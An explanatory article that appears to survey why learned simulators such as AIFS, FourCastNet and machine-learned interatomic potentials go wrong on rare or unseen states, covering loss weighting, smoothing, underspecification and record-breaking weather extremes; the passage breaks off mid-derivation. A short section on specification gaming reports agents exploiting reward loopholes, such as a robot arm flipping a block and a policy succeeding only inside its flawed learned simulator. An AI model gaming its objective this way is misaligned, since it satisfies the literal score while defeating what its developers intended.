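# Why learned simulators fail in rare regions, and how sampling rare states tests and improves them

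## What a learned simulator is, and what counts as a rare region

A learned simulator is a model trained on data to predict how a system behaves, which people then use in place of the system itself or of a slower simulator that they trust. Depending on the field it goes by the name of surrogate, emulator or world model. The reference system is whatever it stands in for, and the standard by which its users judge it: the real atmosphere, say, or a quantum-mechanical calculation. A learned simulator can score well on data that its developers kept back for testing and still be badly wrong in states that its training data seldom or never contained. (A state is a description of the system at one moment.)

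### Why people replace the reference system

The usual reason for using a learned simulator is that it needs less computing power. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which steps the equations of the atmosphere forward in time. Forecasts of that kind use on the order of 1,000 processors, according to *AIFS* (2024), which describes the centre's learned alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System. The learned model needs a single graphics processor. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes. An ensemble version produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes. ECMWF (2025) estimated that it runs over ten times faster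 than the physics-based system and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy. ECMWF still needs the older system, because AIFS takes its starting state from a physics-based analysis of current observations.

In chemistry the slow system is itself a calculation. Density functional theory (DFT) estimates the energy of a group of atoms from the behaviour of their electrons. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms multiplies the time by eight. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of learned replacements from Meta, trained on close to 500 million atomic structures, whose computing time only doubles. The inputs are the same as for DFT: the position and element of each atom and, where needed, the total charge and spin. The output is an energy, and the slope of that energy with respect to an atom's position gives the force on the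 atom. A simulation program uses the forces to move every atom a little, calculates new forces, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. If each step took an hour of DFT, a million steps would take more than a century, whereas the learned model takes under a second per step.

Learning by trial and error may need a very large number of trials, and a physical robot can only perform them in real time. The trials train a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) proposes letting the policy practise mostly inside a learned simulator, which predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each action, and keeping the real robot for collecting data and checking results. Hand-written simulators are already used for such practice, but Yang points out that policies trained in them often do worse on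 real hardware because the rendered images and the physics both differ from the real ones. A simulator learned from recordings of the robot might reproduce details that no programmer wrote down, but only for the kinds of motion in the recordings.

### Training and the held-out test

AIFS is the worked example. Its training data are states from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, from 1979 to 2022. The training distribution is how often each kind of state occurs in the process that produced the data. For AIFS, that is the climate of those 44 years as recorded in ECMWF's analysis, which includes many ordinary days and few record storms.

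The model receives two states, the present one and the one six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. The training program then compares the prediction with the record and computes a loss, here the squared difference. With f for the simulator, xᵢ for the i-th input and yᵢ for the recorded outcome, the average loss over N examples is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, again and again, in the direction that lowers L. Moldovan and colleagues made 260,000 such adjustments, each on a batch of 16 examples, and followed them with a shorter stage in which the model practised on its own successive predictions up to 72 hours ahead. Their loss also carries weights. An error near the ground counts up to five times as much as the same error in the stratosphere, for instance, so even before any question of rarity the average reflects somebody's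 judgement of what matters.

A held-out test repeats the measurement on data from the same source that were not used in training. For AIFS, these data came from 2023. In the middle of the forecast range, its forecasts were as accurate as the physics-based system's forecasts of the same weather made 12 to 24 hours later. A result like this rules out mere memorisation. It also gives a fair estimate of the average error on future states, provided those states occur about as often as they did in the test data.

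That proviso can fail even when the weather has not changed. When ECMWF prepared a new version of its physics-based system, the analyses that AIFS starts from changed in character. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the first AIFS's errors in temperature two metres above the ground then rose by up to 20%. Further training on analyses from the new system removed the loss of skill almost everywhere. A small loss remained in the Arctic, which they attribute to the shortage of training data for winter sea ice. The corrected model is now in service, and the ensemble version was switched over on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, *AIFS ENS v2*, 2026).

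It can also fail because of the way people use the simulator. In *Contrastive Regularization of Machine Learning Potentials*, Tzivrailis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2026) trained models of ethanol and aspirin that predicted held-out energies and forces to within the accuracy chemists ask for. But simulations run with those models drifted into distorted molecular shapes, to which the models assigned energies up to about 10 kcal/mol below anything in the reference data. The formula for L has a term for each training example and none for any other arrangement of the atoms, so a false low-energy state far from the data raises neither the training loss nor the held-out error. Tzivrailis and colleagues call such false states a statistical inevitability, because the share of possible arrangements that a finite data set covers shrinks exponentially as atoms are added. Results from two small molecules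 are weak evidence that such states are inevitable, but they do show that a model with a good held-out score can produce a bad simulation.

### Rare, absent and unlike anything in the data

A rare region is a set of possible states with few or no training examples. A state that is rare in one source of data may be common in another. In acetylacetone, a small organic molecule, a hydrogen nucleus can hop from one oxygen atom to the other. The review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) compares how often this happens in different simulations. An ordinary simulation at 350 kelvin produced no hops in half a nanosecond, while one at 620 kelvin produced 48. A method that steers the simulation toward states where the model is uncertain produced 90 at 350 kelvin. The training data from the ordinary 350 kelvin run would have contained no examples of the hop, and neither would a test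 sample held out from that run.

Such gaps matter more when users care about atypical states, as they often do in materials science. *Data-Efficient Construction of Material-Specific Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials from Ab Initio Molecular Dynamics* (2026) observes that for many problems the quantity of interest depends more on rare or collective arrangements of atoms than on the ones a simulation visits most.

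People often use "rare" for three different situations. In the mildest, the state is uncommon in the training data but present, and a tester can pick similar examples out of the held-out data and score them separately. Heavy rain is an example. Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS forecast daily totals above 10 millimetres less often than they occurred and did worse on them than the physics-based system, though it did better on moderate rain. They suspect the smoothing effect of squared error and the model's coarse grid, so poor results in a rare region do not by themselves show that rarity caused them.

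A state may also be missing from the training data but closely resemble states that are in it. This is true of nearly every state a simulator meets, since no two days of weather are identical, and a model that has learned anything should handle such states by interpolating. Success on them should not be mistaken for an ability to handle states unlike the training data. *Overcoming speed-accuracy trade-offs with medium-sized interatomic potentials* (2026) guards against this mistake by splitting its data by parent structure, so that no variant of a validation structure appears in training. The unused frames of the training trajectories go into a separate set labelled "near-train". A random split would have put such near-duplicates of the training data in the validation set and inflated the score. Holding out the whole of 2023, as ECMWF did, is a similar precaution, because a single hour taken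 out of a training year looks much like the hours on either side of it.

A state is out-of-distribution when the training distribution never, or almost never, produces it. The term describes the process that generated the data, so a state's absence from one finite sample does not prove that it is out-of-distribution. Some benchmarks include a separate test set for such states. For reactions at catalyst surfaces, Wood and colleagues report that an older model, GemNet, had errors in one key energy of about 164 thousandths of an electronvolt on ordinary held-out data and 343 on an out-of-distribution set. A medium-sized UMA model had errors of 32 and 46, both well below their rough target of 100 for practical use. The test set keeps its out-of-distribution label regardless of a model's training data, but UMA was trained on five large datasets from different branches of chemistry, which may have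 covered some of what was new to GemNet.

Judging likeness is even harder for weather. In January 2025, a snowstorm struck the Gulf Coast of the United States and broke records at several stations. Moldovan and colleagues describe it as far outside the training distribution, with no clear analogue in the historical data, yet AIFS predicted the snowfall ten days ahead, earlier than the physics-based system did. The model may have learned something general about how snowstorms form, or the storm may have been new only for that stretch of coast, its ingredients having occurred together often enough elsewhere. One storm, chosen as a case study, is not enough to tell which explanation is right. *AI nie radzi sobie z ekstremalną pogodą. Zaskakujące wyniki badań*, a Polish news report from Geekweek on a 2026 study, says that learned models did worse than a physics-based one on record-breaking extremes.

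A state can also be hard to predict without being rare. Weather stations report clear and fully overcast skies more often than partial cloud, but Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS predicts both too seldom and intermediate values too often. This happens because of the squared loss. Suppose that, several days ahead, the probability of overcast (cloud cover 1) is p and the probability of clear sky (cloud cover 0) is 1 − p. A forecast of cover c then has the expected loss p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest at c = p. If the chances are even, forecasting half cover has an expected loss of 0.25, while forecasting either clear or overcast has an expected loss of 0.5. More examples of clear and overcast days would not change this, because it results from the loss and from real uncertainty about the future.

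### Two uses of "specification gaming"

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. They attribute such behaviour to faults in the task specification, which they take to include the training environment and its simulator.

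Strictly used, the term means that a search for a high score has found a loophole. When the loophole is an error in a learned simulator, the search may be the training of a policy. For example, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, found that a game-playing policy succeeded only inside its learned copy of the game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), still lists this hazard.

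The looser use concerns the training of the simulator itself. Developers want a model that is reliable wherever people will use it, but they train it to minimise average error, and a model can have a low average error and still be unreliable in some of those places. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* comes close to this language when it explains that learned forecasts blur cold fronts and storm centres because training in effect rewards a safe average. ECMWF met the same conflict while tuning AIFS. More aggressive training on long forecasts can raise the headline scores considerably, but it also adds to the blurring, and Moldovan and colleagues settled for a compromise they themselves call subjective.

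This second case fits the wording of the definition, but it does not resemble an agent exploiting a loophole. Training searches over settings of the model's internal numbers, but it measures error only on the states in the data and does not look for states where the simulator is wrong. Unlike blurring, a large error in a rare region does not lower the loss. It persists because the average includes so few examples from that region. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better learning algorithm may find intricate loopholes that a weaker one would miss, so in the strict case the problem can grow as the search becomes more powerful. In a region without examples, however, training longer on the same data gives no error there to correct.

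## How a low average error can hide a large error in a rare region

Where the training data contain a few examples from a rare region, the region's error does enter the loss, but only in proportion to how often the region occurs. Divide the possible states into regions that do not overlap. Let pₖ be the probability that the training distribution produces a state in region k, and let Lₖ be the average squared error over the states in that region. The expected loss is then

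L = Σₖ pₖLₖ

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which is the slope of L with respect to each of the model's internal numbers. Each pₖ is a constant, so the gradient is a sum with the same weights:

∇L = Σₖ pₖ∇Lₖ

A region with probability one in a thousand contributes, on average, only a thousandth of its own gradient to each training update. Ordinary training weights each region by how often it appears in the data, though developers can multiply the losses of rare examples by a larger factor.

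### One state in a thousand

Suppose that the common region has probability 0.999 and the simulator's root-mean-square error there is 0.1. (The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error.) The rare region has probability 0.001 and a root-mean-square error of 2, twenty times as large. The overall figure is

√(0.999 × 0.1² + 0.001 × 2²) = √0.01399 ≈ 0.118

Without the rare region, the overall error would be 0.100 instead of 0.118. A developer who measured 0.118 would have little reason to suspect a bad region, because a simulator slightly worse everywhere could produce the same number. Correcting the rare region during training also lowers the overall error only slightly. Halving the error there, from 2 to 1, lowers the overall error to about 0.105, and so does cutting the common region's error by 16%.

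Among 10,000 training examples, about 10 come from the rare region. If the training program uses batches of 16, as ECMWF did for AIFS, only about one batch in 63 contains a rare example. A test set of 1,000 has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no rare examples, and the score then comes out near 0.100. Fewer than one such test set in fifty contains four or more, and even four are too few to measure the error in the region precisely. A tester can instead choose rare states deliberately and use importance weights to correct for oversampling them.

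The model with the lower average error can also be the worse choice for someone who cares about the extremes. Wade and Teferra (2026), in *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, trained networks to predict the temperature across a plate with a random heat source defined by four random numbers. The reference temperatures came from a finite-element solver, a standard numerical method for equations like the heat equation. In the harder version of the problem, half of the sources gave a peak temperature below 712 kelvin, but the highest peak was 1,109 kelvin. They trained one network to minimize its squared error against the solver's temperatures, and another with the same layout to minimize its violation of the heat equation.

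Wade and Teferra recorded the largest error anywhere on the plate for each of 1,500 test cases. These errors averaged 1.70% of the full temperature range for the network trained on solver data and 1.89% for the one trained on the equation. But the data-trained network's worst error was 60 kelvin, against 29 for the other, and 14 of its cases had errors above 6%, against 4. Choosing by the average would therefore have selected the network with more large errors. The averages are close and this is one heat conduction problem, so the result shows that ranking networks by average error can give a different order from ranking them by their largest errors, but not how often this happens.

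### Why the error in a rare region stays large

The small weight pₖ does not by itself cause a large error, because if one setting of the internal numbers were best in every region, minimising L would find it whatever the weights. There must be another cause, and the most obvious is a shortage of examples. Many functions of several variables can fit the same ten examples, and most of them are wrong between and beyond those points.

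Wade and Teferra's data show fairly clearly that the data-trained network failed on very hot plates because it had too few examples of them. As the training set grew from 100 to 400 cases, the network's worst test error fell from 334 kelvin to 60. Its worst error on the training cases stayed below 10 kelvin throughout, so it could evidently represent very hot plates when it had examples. In the milder version of the problem, though, going from 300 to 400 cases left the worst test error at 15 or 16 kelvin. Wade and Teferra point out that the extra cases, drawn at random, included none hotter than those already in the training set.

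An unusual input does not always lead to a large error, either. Some of their test cases had source parameters outside the range of the training cases, and the network they examined most closely still predicted them well. The largest errors came where the predicted temperature was higher than any predicted for the training data. A model may also need few examples if, unlike a large general-purpose network, it has a built-in form suited to the system. For simple linear equations, *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) describes an emulator with the algebraic form of one numerical scheme, fitted to data from a different, lower-fidelity scheme at a single spatial frequency. Over a range of higher frequencies absent from the training data, the emulator came closer to the exact solution than the scheme that had produced the data.

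Limited capacity is a separate problem. A model too simple to fit every region must be inaccurate somewhere, and minimising L puts the error where it adds least to L. *Learning Task-Specific Predictive Models for Scientific Computing* (Yin and Li, 2025) gives an example. The true rate of change of a quantity x is −α|x|, with α > 0, and the training states cover the interval from −1 to 1 evenly. The model is restricted to a straight line, and the line with the smallest mean squared error is flat, predicting a rate of −α/2 for every x. The task is to predict the path of x from a starting value of 1. The true path decays toward zero and never becomes negative, but the predicted path falls at a constant rate and continues below zero.

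Yet the same family of straight lines includes −αx, which matches the true rate at every positive x and so reproduces the path exactly. This line is badly wrong at negative x, so its mean squared error over the whole interval is 2α²/3, eight times that of the flat line, and ordinary training does not produce it.

In Yin and Li's example, the positive states, which the task needs, make up half of the data. Suppose instead that only one training state in a thousand is positive. The best-fitting line is then very close to αx, which suits the negative states but has the wrong sign for the positive ones. A predicted path starting at 1 would grow, while the true path decays. More data in the same proportions would not change this, but a model that can bend at zero would remove the error completely. An error caused by limited capacity also appears on the rare training examples themselves, which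 helps to distinguish it from an error caused by too little data.

Noise matters more in a rare region because there are fewer examples to average it out. If each recorded outcome has a random error of typical size σ, the average of 10 outcomes is uncertain by about σ/√10, or 0.32σ, while the average of 9,990 is uncertain by about 0.01σ. A flexible network may also fit the 10 noisy values closely, so its training error is small but its predictions are wrong. Rain-gauge records have this problem, but reference data from a deterministic solver are largely free of it. More rare examples reduce both the shortage and the effect of the noise, but a larger model trained on the same 10 examples does not.

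### Squared error and the average outcome

A large model with unlimited examples can still miss the peaks in a region if the same input may lead to different outcomes. The cloud-cover forecast in the previous section was a case of this. In general, let Y be the outcome that follows a state x, and c the model's prediction. The expected squared error is

E[(Y − c)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (c − E[Y | x])²

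The variance does not depend on c, and the other term is zero when c equals the conditional mean E[Y | x], which is the average of the outcomes that can follow x. Minimising squared error therefore pushes a model toward that average, even if it is a value that never occurs.

Suppose a storm will bring a wind of 40 metres per second to one of five neighbouring grid cells and 10 to the other four, and the available information makes each cell equally likely to get the stronger wind. The conditional mean is 16 in each cell, and forecasting 16 everywhere gives a summed squared error of 24² + 4 × 6² = 720. A forecast of 40 in one cell and 10 in the others looks more realistic, but it is right only one time in five and otherwise makes two errors of 30. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 1,800 = 1,440, twice that of the flat forecast. Training on a million more storms would only make the estimate of 16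 more precise.

The same reasoning explains why extreme predictions are too infrequent overall. The variance of the outcomes equals the variance of their conditional means plus the average variance that remains once x is known. The best predictions under squared error are those conditional means, so unless x determines the outcome, they vary less than the weather does and will tend to put too few days above a high threshold. Moldovan and colleagues suspected this kind of smoothing when AIFS forecast too little heavy rain. A model that generates several possible outcomes can avoid this smoothing by putting the full peak in a different cell each time.

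Changing to absolute error may make the problem worse. *Navigating the Noise* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model trained on absolute error approaches the conditional median. The median in each of the five cells is 10, so the storm would not appear in the forecast.

Lin and colleagues also tested the switch to absolute error in a climate model. They trained networks to simulate clouds, radiation and small-scale turbulence, 330 networks for each of nine designs, and ran the model with each network for a simulated year. Training on absolute error lowered the held-out error slightly and raised the share of runs that finished without crashing from 43% to about 75%. Lin and colleagues had expected the temperature error to fall too, but among the runs that finished, the typical error rose from 3.48 kelvin to about 4.6.

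A high error in a rare region does not necessarily mean that the simulator has learned the region badly, because part of the squared error is variance that no single prediction can remove. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to tests of climate emulators. A warmer climate is likely to be more erratic, and so harder for any model to predict, but earlier comparisons across climates treated all of them as equally predictable.

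### Underspecification: equal scores, different models

When data only loosely determine a function, many different models can fit them equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the standard treatment of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline (the data, model design and training procedure together) underspecified if it can produce many models with equally strong held-out scores. An arbitrary choice may determine which model it produces, such as the random seed, the number that sets the model's starting values and the order of the examples. Underspecification shows up as differences in behavior between these models, whereas a misleading pattern in the data would tend to give them all the same fault.

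The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic simulator with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible and the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits an infection that lasts one day with β = 1.1 or one that lasts 20 days with β = 0.15. By the standard formula for this model, the share of the population infected at the peak is about 0.4% in the first case and 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D used in the fitting, even though they had generated the data from the same equations they were fitting.

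Records of the real climate have a similar weakness. They contain a single history, in which the influences on the climate changed together. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that a model trained on this history may learn correlations that fail in a different climate.

The first evidence for large networks came from image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard classifier that differed only in the random seed. On the ordinary test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's ordinary test score was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated pictures. The spread depended on the kind of change, and for photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings the standard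 deviation was only 0.2 points.

They also analysed a simplified network mathematically and found that a small shift in the inputs, chosen to increase one trained model's error, could triple that error while barely affecting another model with the same score. Chance differences between training runs also make designs harder to compare. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows that, in medical imaging, accounting for these differences means stronger evidence is needed to claim that one design is better than another.

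This effect is familiar in chemistry simulators. *Introduction to machine learning potentials for atomistic simulations* (2024) explains that two models fitted from different starting values will give very different predictions for arrangements of atoms that the training data do not cover. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, tested ocean emulators trained on a climate model's simulation of the pre-industrial climate. They gave the emulators winds and surface heating from the same climate model's simulation of 6,000 years ago, when a different orbit gave the Earth different seasons. Almost all the temperatures and salinities in the older climate lay within the range of the training data, but the seasonal timing and spatial patterns of heating were new.

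Subel and Zanna compared copies of the network saved at different stages of training. The copies varied substantially in how well they reproduced the ocean's response to the new conditions, and their error on the usual test did not predict this variation, which is an example of underspecification. Still, all the copies got much of the large-scale pattern near the surface right and made the response too weak.

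*Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025) proposes detecting the problem by training several models and checking whether they disagree, because networks that agree on the training distribution need not agree outside it. In Subel and Zanna's experiment, however, the spread among emulators had no correlation with their skill.

Lin and colleagues found that training on three climates instead of one made no detectable difference to the held-out error, but it raised the share of completed runs by 27 percentage points and lowered the typical temperature error by about 0.24 kelvin. Because the training sets differed, this comparison is less controlled than one between networks that differ only in their random seed. A year-long run can also fail for reasons other than sparse training data. Within the study's standard design, networks with lower held-out error still tended to have lower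 error in the climate model, with a rank correlation of 0.855 among the runs that finished.

Other simulators hardly vary from seed to seed. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports that an atmospheric emulator trained with four seeds produced visually indistinguishable climates, and that every 1,000-year run was stable. Wade and Teferra likewise found that the seed made no significant difference to their comparison, including the large errors on hot plates. Models trained with different seeds can therefore agree with one another and all be wrong in the same rare region.

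A simulator that does well on one unfamiliar set of conditions may also do well on another. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained up to 200 small networks to predict rainfall. In three of the four regions, networks that did better when trained on the cooler season and tested on the warmer one also tended to do better when trained on the 1980s and tested on recent years. Each simulator therefore has to be tested on the kind of state its users care about, to measure how loosely the training data constrain its predictions there.

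### When the error does not matter

A large error in a rare region matters little for some uses. In the two-region example, it changes the estimated long-run average of the predicted quantity by at most 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. But if only rare states pass a threshold, an estimate of the probability of passing it depends entirely on the rare region.

An error in a prediction may also leave a decision unchanged. One demanding test of a learned model of atomic forces starts from random arrangements of atoms and uses the model to move the atoms into nearby low-energy structures. *How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) says that relatively large errors are to be expected on such odd structures and should be interpreted in context. In its example, two learned models still produced a chemically sensible dense structure that an older, hand-built formula did not. That may be good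 enough for a chemist who will recalculate the promising structures with DFT anyway.

In other cases, the simulator is never used in the rare region. Yin and Li treat a use of the simulator as a procedure that calls it at a limited list of states. They prove that if small changes in the predictions cause only small changes in the result, the error in the result is at most a constant times the largest error at the listed states. Errors at other states do not affect the result, which is why the line −αx gave a perfect path despite being wrong for every negative x. Because the bound depends on the largest error rather than the average, a large error at one listed state is enough to weaken the guarantee. For predicted paths, the constant also grows roughly exponentially with path length.

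The list of states is hard to know in advance because each prediction helps determine the next state. In Yin and Li's example, the true path always stays positive. With the flat line as the simulator, the predicted path becomes negative after a time of 2/α, and the procedure then calls the simulator at states the real system would never enter.

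## States beyond the training record: weather extremes

In a region with no training examples, a simulator's predictions depend on how the fitted function happens to continue past the data. Weather forecasting is a good field for studying this because new records for heat, cold and wind occur every year, and researchers can compare each one with a learned model's prediction.

### How a network continues past its data

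Many neural networks consist of simple units that compute max(0, wx + b), which is flat on one side of a threshold and a sloping line on the other. With one input x and one layer of such units, the whole network computes

f(x) = c + Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ)

Each unit adds one bend to the network's function. Training uses the bends to fit the data, and past the outermost bend the function is a straight line. The force of wind on a wall grows roughly with the square of wind speed. Suppose the true quantity is exactly x², where x is the wind speed, and the data stop at 30 metres per second. A network that fits those data very closely has a slope of about 60 at the edge. If it has no bends further out, it predicts 900 + 60 × 20 = 2,100 at 50 metres per second, where the true value is 2,500. Other networks use units that level off for large inputs, and these eventually predict a constant. Both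 kinds can fit the data below 30 equally well. The physical law is the same at 50 as at 30, but nothing in the training makes the network follow it beyond the data.

A weather model has many layers and millions of inputs, so nobody can work out its behaviour from a formula like this one, and researchers have to test it. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Scher and Messori on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solution moves endlessly around a butterfly-shaped set of states. A network trained on the whole set reproduced it almost perfectly. When Scher and Messori removed part of the set from the training data, the network did very poorly on that part.

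*Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) reports a larger test, based on a 2017 storm over the Oroville Dam in California. It compares learned models' forecasts of the storm in a warmer climate with those of a physics-based simulation. Within 24 hours, two of the learned models, AFNO and SFNO, had lost almost all of the difference that the warmer climate should have made.

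### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues withheld selected parts of the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 when training FourCastNet, an early learned weather model. "Gray swan" is their term for an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, which falls as the storm intensifies.

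Each training sample is a snapshot of the whole globe. Sun and colleagues deleted every snapshot in which pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale. As a control, they deleted the same number of snapshots at random, matched by season, but kept all the strong storms. They also made one training set that lacked strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific and another that lacked them only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks from different random starting values on each of these four sets and on the full data, for a total of 25 networks.

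The test storms were the 20 cyclones of 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa (roughly Category 5), including Hurricane Lee in 2023. For each training set, five networks each forecast Lee from 51 slightly different starting states, for a total of 255 forecasts. In almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full data or the control set, the pressure fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast a Category 3 storm that weakened at first and whose pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

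The results were the same for the other storms. When the forecast began while a cyclone was still weak, the networks trained without strong cyclones had some skill for about a day. Then, as the real pressure fell past 988 hPa, their predicted intensification slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable and about to break down.

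The usual scores did not reveal that one version could not forecast the strongest storms. All three versions scored similarly on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 cyclones. They also predicted the tracks of the strong storms about equally well, because large-scale winds, which are not rare, largely determine where a cyclone goes.

The networks whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin did much better in that basin than those trained with no strong cyclones at all. They predicted that every test storm would intensify, many to pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly identify the region.

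All the networks had seen low pressures in training, because storms outside the tropics often fall below 988 hPa and many of them remained in the data. These storms did not help, which Sun and colleagues attribute to different physics. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from condensing water vapour and has its strongest winds near the centre, so wind speed rises steeply as the pressure falls. Storms at higher latitudes draw their energy from temperature contrasts and often combine low pressure with light winds. A pressure of 970 hPa can therefore be well within the training range even when the combination of pressure, wind and moisture around it is not.

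Sun and colleagues also checked a physical rule. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward pressure force in a cyclone roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating wind:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around it, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. ERA5 satisfies this balance, but the forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the training data had included strong cyclones. The version trained on the full data still forecast strong storms fairly well, so the missing balance cannot explain the difference between the two versions. In their 2024 preprint, Sun and colleagues infer that enforcing such constraints may not help with unseen storms. This inference is weak because they did not train a network that obeyed the balance.

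Their design rules out many other explanations because the competing versions had the same architecture, loss and test storms, and the control had equally little data. But it covers only one model and one kind of extreme. They attribute this limited scope to the computation required, and say that FourCastNet needed the least computation to train of any such model. Sun and colleagues expect other models to fail in the same way because these models learn in much the same way, but this remains a conjecture.

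### Dubai and the borrowing of events from elsewhere

On 16 April 2024, the United Arab Emirates had unprecedented rain. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that the highest 24-hour total was 259.5 millimetres and that Dubai Airport had 144 millimetres, about a year and a half's worth. The rainfall was roughly twice the highest in the training data for the region, but according to Messori and colleagues, the learned models GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead.

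*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) names two ways this might happen. In extrapolation, a model learns from weaker events how a stronger one would behave. In translocation, it applies what it learned from comparable events in other regions. The Dubai study attributes the successful forecast to dynamically similar events elsewhere in the training data. This fits the transfer between ocean basins. The evidence for that transfer is firmer because it comes from removing one basin's storms from the training data, not from a single well-forecast storm. Retraining GraphCast without the events similar to Dubai's would test the explanation directly.

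A local record is weak evidence that a global weather model has to go beyond its training data, but one recent result looks more like extrapolation. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates sequences of rainfall maps. Its developers set a boundary that separated off the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, and withheld all 96 storm windows beyond it from training, including Hurricane Harvey's. They then generated 32 versions of each withheld storm, many of which lay beyond the boundary. The model was given the storm's real initial rainfall and a setting for extreme storms that the developers had defined on the training data, but no information about the storm's eventual duration or intensity. Producing storms of unseen severity on request is easier than forecasting when one will come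 or estimating how often, but FourCastNet failed to produce cyclones of unseen severity.

### A benchmark of broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on far more cases. Their grid has 244,450 cells covering land outside Antarctica. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest ERA5 temperature from 1979 to 2017. They counted any later temperature above that value in the same cell and month as a heat record, and defined cold and wind records in the same way. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They checked each cell twice a day, so about one case in 1,100 was a heat record. One heat wave can break the record in hundreds of neighbouring cells and at several times, so these records are not separate events.

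They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based system. All four are deterministic, so each gives a single forecast rather than a range of possible outcomes. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models had smaller wind errors at nearly all of them. But on record-breaking events, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, by the widest margin in the first days. The results for 2018 were the same.

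The learned models forecast too few records and made them too mild. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an observation beat the old record. Most of this error was bias, with the models forecasting heat records too cool and cold records too warm. HRES had a much smaller bias, which for cold records hardly changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues say the learned models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the local training data, and call this a structural extrapolation problem.

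The three models also tended to miss the same records, so agreement among them would have been a poor sign that a forecast was reliable.

### How selecting extremes creates a bias

Most of these results come from cases that Zhang and colleagues selected because the outcome was extreme. Selection of that kind makes even a perfect forecast of the average look too timid. Suppose the outcome is Z = S + N, where S is the part that a forecaster can predict and N is unpredictable noise. Let both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of each other. The ideal mean forecast is then S, and its average over all the occasions on which the outcome is z is

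E[S | Z = z] = z · Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(N)) = z/2

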